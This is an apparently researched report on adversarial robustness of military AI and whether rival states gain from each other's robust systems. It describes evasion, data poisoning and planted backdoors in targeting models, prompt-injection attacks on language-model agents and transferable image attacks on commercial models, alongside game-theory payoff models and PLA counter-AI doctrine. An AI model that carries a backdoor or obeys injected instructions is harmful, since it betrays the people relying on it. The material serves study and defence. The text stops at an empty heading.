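# Adversarial robustness between rival militaries: a competitive good or a shared one

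## What adversarial robustness means for a military AI system

Adversarial robustness is the ability of an AI system to keep working when an opponent tries to make it fail. The idea comes from machine learning, where researchers found a little over a decade ago that image classifiers with excellent test scores would mislabel a photograph after a change too small for a person to notice. That discovery led to a large literature on attacks and defences. A system is brittle if it fails easily, whether because of an opponent or unfamiliar conditions.

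Software that picks out tanks in drone footage will face people whose survival depends on fooling it, whereas a shop's product-recognition software may run for years before anyone tries. Rivals such as the United States and China may have conflicting interests in the robustness of each other's systems. Each has an obvious reason to want the other to fix faults that might make its AI open fire by mistake, but might prefer that the other's AI remain easy to trick. Whether rivals compete over robustness or share an interest in it is a strategic question, but the answer depends on technical facts about how attacks work and how well defences hold.

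### How an opponent attacks a model

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), provides the closest thing the field has to an official vocabulary. It classifies attacks by the stage of a model's life cycle when they occur and by what the attacker controls and knows.

An *evasion* attack happens after training. The attacker changes the model's inputs without altering the model itself. For example, an army might fit its trucks with patterned panels that cause a drone's image classifier to label them as farm machinery.

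In *poisoning*, the attacker inserts or alters some of the examples a model learns from during training. For example, a navy might train a ship recogniser partly on photographs from the open internet, where a rival has planted mislabelled pictures of its own frigates. The model would then be bad at recognising frigates, and the navy may not know why.

A *backdoor* is a hidden trigger that an attacker plants in a model, often by poisoning. The model behaves normally until the trigger appears. A targeting model from a compromised supplier could pass every acceptance test and still classify any vehicle with a certain marking as friendly. Vassilev and colleagues point out that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of both the training data and the later inputs, since the attacker has to plant the trigger and then include it in an input.

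Attackers also differ in how much they know about the system. White-box attackers know everything, including its design and training data, while black-box attackers know almost nothing and can at most send inputs and observe the outputs. Grey-box attackers have partial knowledge. A rival military will usually start near the black-box end, because militaries don't publish the inner workings of their targeting systems, but a captured drone or a spy at a contractor could quickly reveal them.

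### Training against the worst case

A classifier contains a great many adjustable numbers, its parameters. Ordinary training adjusts them until the model's average error on typical examples is small. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an attacker inside that average and wrote down what has become the standard objective for robust training:

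$$\min_{\theta}\;\underset{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}{\mathbb{E}}\;\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\; L\big(f_{\theta}(x+\delta),\, y\big)$$

Here $x$ is an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and $y$ is its correct label. $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution that examples come from, roughly the world as the training data represent it, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over that distribution. The model $f_{\theta}$ has parameters $\theta$. The attacker changes the input by $\delta$, chosen from the set $\mathcal{S}$ of changes available to them, and $f_{\theta}(x+\delta)$ is the model's answer to the altered input. The loss $L$ is a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. Without $\delta$ and the "max", the formula describes ordinary training.

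The inner "max" represents an attacker looking for the change in $\mathcal{S}$ that raises the model's loss the most. The defender's task is the outer "min", which means choosing parameters that keep the loss low even under that change. In practice, a computer alternates between the two in a procedure called adversarial training. It takes a training image, repeatedly adjusts the pixels in whichever direction raises the loss while keeping the total change within $\mathcal{S}$, and then updates the model on the altered image with its correct label.

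An attacker looks for a small change to the input that makes the classifier wrong. Suppose a sensor gives two readings between 0 and 1, one for heat ($x_1$) and one for how leafy the outline looks ($x_2$). A simple classifier computes the score $3x_1 - 4x_2$ and labels the object a vehicle if the score is positive. A truck with readings of 0.60 and 0.40 scores 1.80 − 1.60 = 0.20, so the classifier labels it correctly. If the crew can shift each reading by at most 0.05, they can cool the engine a little and add a few branches to get 0.55 and 0.45. The score is then 1.65 − 1.80 = −0.15, and the classifier no longer labels the truck a vehicle.

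The largest drop the crew could cause was 0.05 × (3 + 4) = 0.35, so a truck is safe from this attack only if its score starts above 0.35. Adversarial training searches for parameters that leave that kind of margin. The resulting model may make more mistakes when there is no attack, because parameters that are safe under attack are not always the ones that best separate trucks from trees in ordinary conditions.

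Suppose instead that the weather moves each of the two readings by 0.05, up or down at random. Only one of the four possible combinations flips the answer, so the weather hides the truck one time in four, while the crew hides it every time. The gap is much wider with more inputs. Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels, and each pixel counts for or against "vehicle" with a weight of 1. An opponent who shifts every pixel by 0.01 in the harmful direction moves the score by 100. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move it by about 1.

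The guarantee from Mądry and colleagues covers only the changes in $\mathcal{S}$. If the loss is small for every change in the set, no attack from the set can work, but the training procedure only approximates the true worst case, so it doesn't fully ensure this. For images, they took $\mathcal{S}$ to be all changes that alter no pixel's value by more than a small fixed amount. This definition is mathematically convenient but leaves out most of what soldiers would do to fool a system.

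### Bad luck and bad intent

An attack is meant to cause failure, whereas distribution shift is a change in conditions between training and use that nobody chose for that purpose, as when a classifier trained on desert photographs is first used in snow. Vassilev and colleagues make the same distinction by excluding from their taxonomy flaws that cause failures without an adversary. Whether defences against attack also help prevent accidents is disputed.

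Ordinary testing samples conditions more or less at random, so a good test score can be badly misleading. Suppose a classifier has a 1% error rate and its errors are spread evenly, so that one in a hundred versions of every scene fools it, perhaps because of a different angle or patch of shadow. A tester who draws one version of each scene at random will measure an error rate of about 1%, but an opponent who can choose the version will beat the classifier every time. Even by trying versions at random against a copy of the model, the opponent has about a 95% chance of finding one that fools it within 300 tries, since $1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 0.95$.

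The best-known military example is a test that the defence analyst Paul Scharre describes in his 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*. Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* gives the details. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was developing a system to detect people approaching a squad. Marines spent six days walking around in front of it to supply training data. On the seventh day they had to touch the sensor without being detected, and all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two shuffled up under a cardboard box, and one held a stripped fir tree in front of him.

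Scharre explains the result as distribution shift, because the system had learned what walking people look like and the Marines weren't walking. The gap in the training data was certainly the cause. But the Marines chose the box in order to win, so in this report's terms they carried out an evasion attack, apparently knowing nothing about the software beyond what they had learned in a week with it. If a farmer had happened to walk past behind a large carton, the same miss would have counted as distribution shift. Scharre told Task & Purpose that the test was no guide to what AI could do in 2023, and it is even less useful as a guide now. His observation that the military works in an "inherently adversarial environment", where people will keep adapting, is less dated.

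### The Go programs

The board game Go gave researchers a good way to test whether a sufficiently capable system would still have weaknesses that are easy to exploit. The best Go programs play far better than any human. They learn by playing against themselves, so they face an opponent in every training game, and an attacker can use only legal moves.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. In this grey-box attack, the opponent could query KataGo's network about any position but could not see its parameters. The first version won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without look-ahead, by getting it to pass too early. Training this version took 0.13% as much computing power as training KataGo. The researchers then blocked that tactic and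 trained a second opponent, which led KataGo to build a large ring of stones and fail to recognize that the ring was about to be captured. This opponent won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and still won 72% when KataGo examined ten million positions per move.

These opponents played Go so badly that amateurs beat them, but they had found a weakness in how one program played. Human experts who studied their method could use it too, without a computer's help.

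In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three ways to fix the weakness, which KataGo's makers had not known about. The first was to train the program on positions from the attack, as KataGo's developer had begun doing in late 2022. The hardened program never lost to the original attacker. But when the researchers trained that attacker a little further against the new defence, its win rate rose from 0% to 92%, using 8% of the computing power that had gone into the defence. Next they ran nine rounds of attack and defence, hoping that the attacker would run out of new tricks. A newly trained opponent beat the final program in 81% of games with less than 5% of the program's computing power, although it did worse when the program searched more deeply. The third approach, using a different type of neural network, did not help either.

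Most of the successful attacks were variations on the same ring of stones, which a novice can learn to avoid in an afternoon. The defences made attacks harder to find and less reliable but did not eliminate them. The last attacker from the nine rounds won only 42% of games when the hardened program examined 65,536 positions per move, whereas the original attack had won most of its games against a version of KataGo that searched far more.

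### Where robustness stands now

The standard benchmark for image models is RobustBench, which tests defended classifiers against a fixed set of strong attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) covers all 186 of RobustBench's adversarially trained models. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten categories, the most robust model correctly classifies 93.6% of normal images, and 75.28% when an attacker may shift each colour value by up to 8 steps on a 255-step scale. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues reached 46% against a different attack. On ImageNet, which has larger and more varied pictures, the best model scores 78.80% on normal images and 62.12% under attack, with half the permitted shift.

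Robustness has improved, but robust models are less accurate on ordinary images. The best undefended models reach 99.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 91.0% on ImageNet. A military that adopts the most robust ImageNet model would get about twelve more mistakes per hundred ordinary images, and an attacker could still fool the model on more than a third of them. Part of that gap comes from comparing different network designs, but Bunzel finds that robust models are still, on average, 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points less accurate than undefended models of the same or a similar design. He also notes that the newest entry on the scoreboard dates from 2024.

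These scores cover only one kind of change. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten models from the CIFAR-10 list against changes measured in several ways and found worst-case failures that the standard test had missed. No comparable ranking exists for physical disguises such as cardboard boxes.

Attention has largely moved to language-model agents, systems that read documents and take actions with software tools. The characteristic attack on them is *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions in material the agent will read. An agent that summarises captured documents for an intelligence staff would be an obvious target. The recent history, as Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, recount it, has gone back and forth:

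- By mid-2025, fixed attacks written in advance no longer worked on the leading models.
- In the fall of 2025, attackers that adapted to each defence broke twelve popular ones, and raised success rates from nearly zero to over 90%.
- By the fall of 2026, attacks devised by human testers succeeded less than 1% of the time against some of the newest models.

Kurakin and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, then set a team of AI agents to search for injections together. The most robust model they tested, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, resisted the attacks in 66% of scenarios. Three leading Chinese open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) did so in 1%. The test was harsh on Gemini because the researchers had switched off the protective filters that normally surround it. The injected instructions also asked for harmless actions, which a model may be less inclined to refuse.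 Even so, the agents succeeded in about a third of scenarios, a high rate against a model that human testers had rarely managed to fool.

Defences are improving too. *SecPO* (2026) adapted the kind of adversarial training Mądry and colleagues proposed to language models, and the best of three adaptive attacks succeeded 13.3% of the time, compared with 94.0% against an earlier defence. Filters that look for malicious text face a harder problem because, as *AutoDojo* (2026) puts it, the attacker "always moves last" and can see what the filter catches and rephrase it. The strongest results in the *AutoDojo* benchmark came from systems that restrict which sources may supply the details of an action, without trying to recognise malicious text.

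No widely used defence has the kind of proof that supports much of modern cryptography. Vassilev and colleagues describe most defences as empirical. People adopt them because they seem to work, and a new attack may show that they do not.

### Attacks that travel

Unlike the Go and image attackers, a military attacker often cannot practise on the system it means to beat. *Transferability*, the tendency of an attack built against one model to work against others, is therefore important. An attacker can build or download a stand-in, find an attack that works on it, and try that attack on the real target.

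*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) gives a simple explanation of why an input altered to fool one model can also fool another. Suppose two networks give identical answers to every input but compute them differently. Any altered input that fools one must also fool the other. But tampering with internal calculations in a way that works on one network will usually fail on the other. Real models don't give identical answers, but those that learn similar tasks from similar data presumably share many mistakes.

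According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the ring-of-stones attack on KataGo also beats ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai, Golaxy and FineArt, a program from the Chinese company Tencent. Separate teams in different countries built these programs, but they all had the same weakness.

Attacks that use altered images also transfer from one model to another. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), one altered photograph of a panda led commercial models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to describe a dog. A stronger method, in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026), succeeded on average 66.7% of the time against five commercial models whose inner workings the attackers could not see.

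But results vary widely around these averages. Images made with the method in *Reorienting Adversarial Optimization for Transferable Vision-Language Attacks* (2026) to fool one model also fooled a closely related model about 84% of the time, and a model of a different design between 32% and 50% of the time, depending on the task. How well attacks transfer from one model to another also doesn't predict how well they transfer in the other direction. Closed commercial models are generally harder to attack than open ones, and *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) attributes this to their being less similar to any substitute model available to the attacker. A military model trained on classified imagery may be less similar still, but it may also be built on a public model and inherit its weaknesses.

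### Robust against whom?

Almost every figure above would change with a different attacker. Gemini 4 Argon resisted every attack that three weaker Gemini models devised in 150 attempts per scenario. When it attacked a copy of itself, resistance fell to 87% with the same number of attempts and to 66% with about twice as many. Tseng and colleagues built this dependence into their definitions by asking how much computing power an opponent needs to beat a Go program, and whether the program makes losing blunders that a human would not.

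A failed attack is also weak evidence on its own that a system is robust. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a defence for language-model agents, reports that an adaptive attack on that defence found nothing. The paper does not count this as a success, because the attack never received enough feedback to improve, and it limits its claims to fixed attacks. A defence ministry whose own testers have failed to break a system is in much the same position, except that its rival may have better testers and will not publish what they find.

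A claim that a military AI system is "robust" is therefore incomplete unless it names the attacker. From here on, robustness means robustness against a particular opponent with particular knowledge and capabilities.

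## When a safety property is shared and when it is competitive

Fixing a fault in an AI system nearly always helps its owner. Whether the fix also helps the owner's rival depends on what the system does and on what the two sides might fight about. Economists and international relations scholars developed most of the vocabulary for such questions decades ago to discuss trade and alliances.

### Kinds of good

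A *public good*, such as a storm warning on the radio, is something that people can use without leaving less for others and that nobody can stop them from using. A *club good*, such as an encrypted satellite signal, also serves many users at once, but its owner can shut people out. A *positional good* is valuable to the extent that its owner has more of it than others do. A tank gun with a range of three kilometres helps much more against an enemy whose guns reach two kilometres than against one whose guns reach four.

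Different aspects of robustness fall into different categories. The form of adversarial training that Mądry and colleagues published is a public good, because anyone can read how it works and one army's use of it doesn't leave less for others. An improved version that the United States shared only with its allies would be a club good. The advantage it gave in battle would be positional, since it would depend on how easily the enemy's systems failed.

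A good can be public in this sense even if rivals don't want each other to have it. Instructions for making nerve gas are a public good once they are on the internet, but governments would much prefer that their enemies never read them. Shared and competitive goods, by contrast, are defined by what rivals want. A *shared good* is a property that each rival wants both sides to have. A *competitive good* is one that each rival wants for itself and does not want the other to have.

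A racing driver wants the steering in other cars to hold, because a car that loses its steering may hit anyone, but wants their engines to be slow. Reliable steering is therefore a shared good, and engine speed is a competitive one. Brakes are harder to classify because good ones prevent collisions but also let a driver slow down later before each corner, and so overtake. Adversarial robustness in a military system is like the brakes, because the same improvement can both prevent a disaster and help a military win a fight.

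### The relative-gains debate

In the 1980s, scholars of international relations argued over how far states can cooperate when no higher authority can enforce their promises. Liberal institutionalists thought that states would often cooperate if each gained, and that international institutions could help. Realists answered that a state also has to consider its relative gains, meaning how much it gains compared with its rival.

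Both camps reasoned with the *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each player does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, although both would do better if both cooperated. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), an essay that is scathing about the debate, gives typical payoffs. If both players cooperate, each loses 1, and if both refuse, each loses 5. If only one cooperates, that player loses 10 and the other loses nothing. Over three rounds, each player loses 15 if both always refuse but only 3 if both always cooperate, which is the liberal case in its simplest form. The dilemma can arise even if the players aren't selfish. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, members of a group who rationally pursue any goals may each achieve less than if they had not pursued them rationally.

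Joseph Grieco made the realist case in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988). He argued that a state's fundamental goal in any relationship is to "prevent others from achieving advances in their relative capabilities". Such a state will turn down a deal that would bring it large benefits if it expects its partner to benefit more. Grieco also put the idea into a formula, which Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, restates and criticises. In simpler notation, it is

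$$U = x - k(y - x)$$

where $x$ is the state's own payoff, $y$ is its partner's, and $k$ is the state's sensitivity to the gap between them. Grieco held that $k$ is above zero even between allies.

In Lieshout's example, a state expects 25 units from a deal and its partner expects 60. If $k$ is 0.7, the deal is worth 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5 to the state, which therefore accepts, although its partner gains more than twice as much. If $k$ were 0.75, it would refuse. Lieshout treats this as a defect, because under Grieco's verbal rule the state refuses whenever its partner gains more. The formula seems more believable than the verbal rule, since few governments would give up a large benefit over a trivial difference. Lieshout's other objection, that Grieco left out what happens if there is no deal, is harder to answer. A state that faces destruction by a common enemy will join an alliance even if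 its ally gains far more from it.

Grieco's formula also leaves open why a state should care about the gap. People may simply dislike it, and *An Exploratory Foray into the Inclination to Cooperate* (Stark and Kosiorowski, 2026) models cooperation among individuals who find it stressful to be worse off than others. For states, Powell (1991) argued instead, in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, that concern for relative gains comes from the constraints they face and not from their preferences. The states in his model care only about their own welfare, but they can go to war, and a state that has gained more from cooperation may be able to use the difference to attack its partner. Cooperation collapses if the losses from fighting are low enough to make an attack a real option, but the same states with the same preferences can cooperate if the losses are so high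 that neither side would try it.

Relative gains matter when a state can turn them into force. A rival can do little harm with slightly higher earnings from trading bananas, but it may be able to do a lot with drones that are slightly harder to fool. The 2024 essay also concludes from Powell's later work that scholars should explain how much a state cares about relative gains, for instance by whether attacking is easier than defending, instead of treating that concern as an assumption that one school makes and the other rejects.

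Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, accepted that concern about relative gains hinders cooperation between two states, but found that it matters much less when the states are not already in a prisoner's dilemma or when there are more than two competitors. Suppose a deal gives A 2 units, B 3 units and four other states nothing. A falls 1 unit behind B but moves 2 units ahead of each of the other four, so A should sign if it worries equally about all its rivals.

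This is less reassuring for the United States and China than for most pairs of states. Snidal allowed that relative gains may still affect the pattern of cooperation when a few states are more central than the rest, and in military AI each of these two governments worries far more about the other than about anyone else. Whether they start in a prisoner's dilemma depends on what the AI does.

### A small model

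The following model is only an illustration. Nobody has measured its quantities, and the numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

Two rivals, A and B, use AI systems for the same military job. Their robustness, $r_A$ and $r_B$, lies between 0 (the system fails whenever anything goes wrong) and 1 (it never fails). A's payoff is

$$U_A = qV(r_A - r_B) - sH(1 - r_B) - c(1 - r_A)$$

and B's payoff is the same with A and B swapped.

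The term $qV(r_A - r_B)$ represents the military contest. $V$ is how much A stands to win or lose, and $q$ is the chance of a contest in which these systems matter, so $qV$ is the expected military stake. This part of the payoff is purely positional because only the difference in robustness counts. The term $sH(1 - r_B)$ is the damage A suffers because B's system is brittle. $H$ is the size of the harm if a failure reaches A, and $s$ is the chance that it does. $c$ is the damage to A from its own system's failures, such as shooting down its own aircraft, apart from any advantage they give B.

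If B's robustness rises by a small amount, A loses $qV$ times that amount in the contest and gains $sH$ times that amount in safety. A therefore wants B brittle exactly when

$$qV > sH$$

A always wants to be robust, since each unit of its own robustness is worth $qV + c$. If these values are the same for both sides, robustness is a competitive good when $qV$ is larger than $sH$ and a shared good when it is smaller.

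Powell's argument concerns $q$. If force is out of the question, $q$ is zero, and A has no reason to want B's systems to fail. But $q$ covers more than the chance of war. In the model in Fearon's *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (2018), arms also influence how states settle disputes without fighting. This fits the modern view of war, which IGCC (2025), a University of California research institute, describes as a failure of bargaining. If both governments know that B's drones are easy to fool, A can press harder in a dispute over an island, even if nobody fires a shot. The military stake may therefore be considerable even in a peace that both sides expect to last.

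### Two cases

Suppose each side has made a discovery about robustness that the other lacks. If A shares its discovery, B's robustness rises by 0.1, and if B shares, A's rises by 0.1. Suppose also that sharing has no direct downside and, for now, that it reveals nothing about the sharer's own systems.

The first example is *target recognition*, the software that picks out tanks and trucks. Its failures matter a great deal in battle but only occasionally hurt the other side outside battle, so let $qV = 5$, $sH = 0.5$ and $c = 1$. If A shares and B does not, A's payoff changes by 0.1 × (0.5 − 5) = −0.45. If B shares and A does not, A gains 0.1 × (5 + 1) = 0.6. If both share, A gets the sum of the two, 0.15. Each cell below gives A's change in payoff, then B's.

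| Target recognition | B shares | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| A shares | +0.15, +0.15 | −0.45, +0.60 |
| A withholds | +0.60, −0.45 | 0, 0 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If B shares, A gets 0.60 by withholding and 0.15 by sharing. If B withholds, A gets 0 by withholding and −0.45 by sharing. A is better off withholding either way, and so is B. Both therefore keep their discoveries secret and get 0, though each would get 0.15 if both shared. Mutual secrecy is an *equilibrium*, which W. W. Norton's *A Primer on Game Theory* defines as an outcome in which each side is making its best response to the other and so has no incentive to change.

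Now suppose the AI helps decide whether a nuclear attack is under way. A false alarm in B's missile warning system could lead B to launch at A. The chance may be small, but the harm to A would be enormous. With $qV = 5$ and $c = 1$ as before, but $sH = 100$, the result reverses, though real warning systems are more complicated than this example.

| Missile warning | B shares | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
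| A shares | +10.1, +10.1 | +9.5, +0.6 |
| A withholds | +0.6, +9.5 | 0, 0 |

If A shares alone, its payoff rises by 0.1 × (100 − 5) = 9.5. A should share regardless of what B does, and it needs no treaty, inspection or promise in return. It should even be willing to pay B to install the fix.

Grieco's worry about relative gains doesn't change this, as one would expect from Snidal's result. When A shares alone, B gains 0.6 and A gains 9.5, because B's false alarm would have endangered A. A government that cared about the gap would have one more reason to share. In target recognition, caring about the gap makes sharing alone look even worse. A loses 0.45 and B gains 0.60, so the gap grows by 1.05. If A weighted the gap at $k = 1$, its payoff would fall from −0.45 to −1.50. Adding $k$ to this model arguably counts the same fear twice, though, since $qV$ already measures what a lead in robustness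 is worth.

### Competitive goods can still leave room for a deal

The payoff of 0.15 in the target-recognition table shows that "competitive" doesn't have to mean that nothing is available for both sides to gain. When both share, the military terms cancel, because neither side moves ahead of the other. What remains for each is

$$0.1 \times (sH + c)$$

Both sides' software now makes fewer mistakes, so each side loses less from its own failures and is a little safer from the other's. The joint gain is 0.15 whatever the size of the military stake, but the temptation to take the other side's discovery and give nothing back grows with the stake. A gains an extra 0.45 by withholding instead of sharing when $qV = 5$, and an extra 4.95 when $qV = 50$.

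The joint gain vanishes only if $sH$ and $c$ are both zero. The contest would then resemble two people dividing a dollar, where one can get more only if the other gets less. The political scientist R. Harrison Wagner argued that any good important enough to fight over can be divided, and therefore that all gains are relative. The 2024 essay follows him on this. His argument is reasonable for territory but less convincing for robustness, because an army whose software stops mistaking ambulances for missile launchers is better off even if its enemy's software improves just as much.

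The fact that robustness is competitive therefore does not by itself rule out cooperation on it. The governments would need some way to ensure that both sides share, as they do in trade and arms control. If $sH$ and $c$ were zero, there would be nothing to gain from such an arrangement.

### When sharing exposes the sharer

Sharing a discovery can also reveal information about A itself, which the discussion so far has ignored. If A gave B a detailed account of how it hardened its target recogniser, B would learn which attacks A's engineers had thought of, and perhaps which they had missed. B might also learn what kind of network A uses and build a better stand-in for practising attacks. American officials had a similar worry about sharing the details of nuclear locks.

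Suppose that this exposure lowers A's robustness by $l$. A then loses a further

$$(qV + c)\,l$$

because each unit of its own robustness was worth $qV + c$. With the target-recognition numbers and $l = 0.05$, the extra loss is 6 × 0.05 = 0.3, so the cost to A of sharing alone rises from 0.45 to 0.75.

If both sides share and expose themselves equally, the effects on the military balance again cancel. Each side's gain is then $(0.1 - l)(sH + c)$. At $l = 0.05$ the gain is 0.075, half of what it would be without exposure. At $l = 0.1$ the exposure cancels the entire benefit of the discovery, and above that, both sides end up worse off than if neither had shared.

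Leakage can also stop a state from sharing something that it would like its rival to have. With $sH = 10$ and the other numbers unchanged, A is better off if B is robust, and sharing would gain A 0.5 if nothing leaked. But if $l$ is above about 0.083, A loses more than that from the exposure, so it keeps the discovery to itself. In the missile-warning case, $sH$ is so large that no leak could outweigh the gain from sharing. Even if A's robustness fell from 1 to 0, A would lose 6 and still be 3.5 ahead.

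Rivals will therefore not always share robustness techniques, even when robustness is a shared good. How often leakage prevents sharing depends on how much of a technique A can explain without describing the system A uses it on. A general training method probably reveals little about that system, while a list of the attacks that beat last year's model could reveal a great deal.

### What the model omits

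The model treats every quantity as known, but governments would have to guess at most of them. Suppose A thinks a fault in B's target recogniser is probably minor, with $sH = 0.5$, but may be in software that B also uses for missile warning, with $sH = 100$. If the chance of the second possibility is above about 4.5%, the expected harm exceeds the military stake of 5, and A should want B to fix the fault. A small chance of catastrophe can therefore outweigh a fairly large military advantage. Officials may not reason this way, however, particularly if their own service would gain the advantage and preventing the catastrophe is someone else's job.

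A may also know little about B's starting point. If B has already made A's discovery, sharing it gives B nothing and may still expose A. If A's engineers have made much more progress than B's, A has more to give away than to receive. Suppose A's discovery would raise B's robustness by 0.2, while B's would raise A's by only 0.1. In the target-recognition case, the exchange changes A's payoff by 0.6 − 0.9 = −0.3. A would refuse even if it were certain that B would share its discovery in return.

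With those numbers, A accepts an exchange only if B's improvement is at most a third larger than its own. At $qV = 50$, the limit falls to about 3%. This is Grieco's concern, but as Powell argued, it comes from the military stake rather than a dislike of seeing others do better. The higher the stake, the more closely the two contributions have to match, and negotiators probably could not measure the value of a robustness technique to within 3% before seeing it. B could make up the difference with something else A wants, such as a trade concession.

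The two governments might not agree on whether robustness is shared or competitive. If $qV$ is 5 for both, but A expects harm of 10 from B's failures and B expects harm of 2 from A's, then A wants B's systems to be robust, while B wants A's to be brittle. A therefore helps B with robustness but gets no help in return, and B might suspect a trick.

Repeated dealings improve the prospects for cooperation. Suppose that A and B exchange discoveries every year, that new attacks wear their robustness back down in between, and that each side will stop sharing for good if the other withholds. Let $\delta$ be the weight that a government puts on next year's payoff relative to this year's. In the target-recognition case without leakage, sharing every year is worth $0.15/(1 - \delta)$, while cheating brings 0.6 once and nothing afterwards. Sharing is at least as good if

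$$\frac{0.15}{1 - \delta} \geq 0.6, \qquad \text{that is, if } \delta \geq 0.75$$

With leakage of 0.05 on each side, the requirement rises to about 0.91. These thresholds also assume that each side notices when the other cheats. If a laboratory sends nothing this year, its counterpart would find it hard to tell whether it is hiding a breakthrough or has had a bad year.

A long horizon can also make agreement harder to reach, because a state bound by the terms for many years has more reason to hold out for better ones. Repetition also requires both sides to survive to the next round. The 2024 essay objects that a prisoner's dilemma in which one player can eliminate the other is no longer a prisoner's dilemma. If a sudden advantage in AI could decide a war, a promise of future cooperation would be worth little.

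The model also leaves out allies. Between the United States and Britain, $q$ is close to zero, so each should want to make the other more robust. But sharing a discovery with more allies makes it more likely to leak to the rival, and a leak may reveal weaknesses that the allies' systems share. A third country or a terrorist group might also attack B's systems in the hope of provoking a war with A. This risk would increase $sH$, and therefore A's interest in B's robustness.

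Perhaps the largest simplification is that $r_B$ is one number. As the Go programs and the language-model agents showed, a system's robustness depends on who is attacking it. A might be happy for B's drones to cope with fog and with a terrorist's forged video, but still want its own jammers to work on them. A can share a technique that protects against fog and forged video but not its jammers, and keep its military advantage. If the technique also protects against the jammers, A has to weigh $qV$ against $sH$.

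## Why a state would want its rival's AI to be easy to fool

The argument that robustness is a competitive good starts from the premise that, in the systems that decide battles, each side gains if it can choose when the other's AI fails. Such systems find targets, steer missiles and drones, or sort intelligence for commanders. If a drone's software misses every truck with a certain panel on the roof, the enemy can put that panel on every truck in a convoy and drive past the drone when it most needs to.

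In the model above, the premise applies where $qV$ is larger than $sH$, which excludes missile warning and other systems whose failure would endanger the other side. Even for the remaining systems, the premise may not hold, though it seems obvious. A weakness in an enemy's AI might also exist in one's own, be too unreliable to exploit, or be so severe that the enemy never uses the AI in battle.

### What the two militaries have written

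Qi (2026), of Peking University, writes in *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications* that the Chinese and US governments each hope AI will make their soldiers and weapons "smarter" than the other's. He calls the contest for military advantage in AI a "classic zero-sum dynamic". Chinese military writers have gone further and openly said they want to undermine the other side's AI.

An article in PLA Daily (2021), the newspaper of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), predicted that deception with false data would spread from people to machines. Its historical example was the Allied preparation for the Normandy landings. The Allies sent twice as many reconnaissance aircraft to Calais as to Normandy, and dropped twice the tonnage of bombs on Calais. Anyone who counted the flights and bombs would have expected the landing at Calais, and a machine trained on those counts would have predicted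 the same. The article mainly warned Chinese commanders not to trust their own data too much.

More recent Chinese writing is about attacking enemy AI. Singer and Graham (2025) report in *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive* that the PLA now trains for what it calls "counter-AI warfare". A PLA Daily article of May 2025 recommended attacking an enemy's data, algorithms and computing power simultaneously. Troops would corrupt the data by planting false examples and using coatings and emitters that make one vehicle look like another to cameras, radar and heat sensors. They would feed the algorithms inputs crafted to trigger fruitless searches, and hit the computers with missiles, cyberattacks and electromagnetic noise. A 2024 study by PLA researchers lists backdoors and adversarial attacks.

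The PLA has practised some of this. In a night exercise at the Zhurihe training base, the Red commander filled the range with decoy guns and imitation troop signals. The Blue force's sensors and AI-assisted targeting took them for real, and Blue seemed to be wiping out Red's artillery. But firing at the decoys gave away Blue's positions, and it had lost more than half its firing units by the time the controllers stopped the exercise. Singer and Graham don't report how Blue would have done without AI, and good decoys have always fooled human gunners too. Their sources show what the PLA thinks about and rehearses, which may differ from what would work against American systems.

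The public American record is thinner. In 2018 Lieutenant General Edward Cardon asked a conference, "Do we need a counter-AI strategy?" (C4ISRNET, *Does the Army need a counter-artificial intelligence strategy?*, 2018), though he seemed at least as worried about what opponents would do to American AI. The current policy is a memorandum of 9 January 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026), which uses the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. In it Secretary Pete Hegseth set up seven priority projects. One of them, Swarm Forge, brings elite combat units together with technologists to find new ways of fighting "with and against AI-enabled capabilities". He didn't explain what fighting against AI would involve, and he left some other initiatives to classified annexes.

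In August 2024, General David Allvin, then chief of staff of the Air Force, argued that an inflatable F-35 was no longer good enough as a decoy because an enemy with advanced algorithms would dismiss it immediately. The Air Force was therefore studying how to imitate an aircraft's signature and the routine activity around it, according to The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers*. People outside government go further. C4ISRNET's *US must develop measures to counter Chinese artificial intelligence* (2025), an opinion article, proposes a doctrine of countermeasures that begins with polluting the language models China uses. In Taiwan, 張志威, in *A Study of the Transformation in PLA Wargaming*, urges the navy to use polluted data and decoys against the PLA's decision-support systems, which he fears will locate Taiwan's hidden forces.

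### How far each side relies on AI

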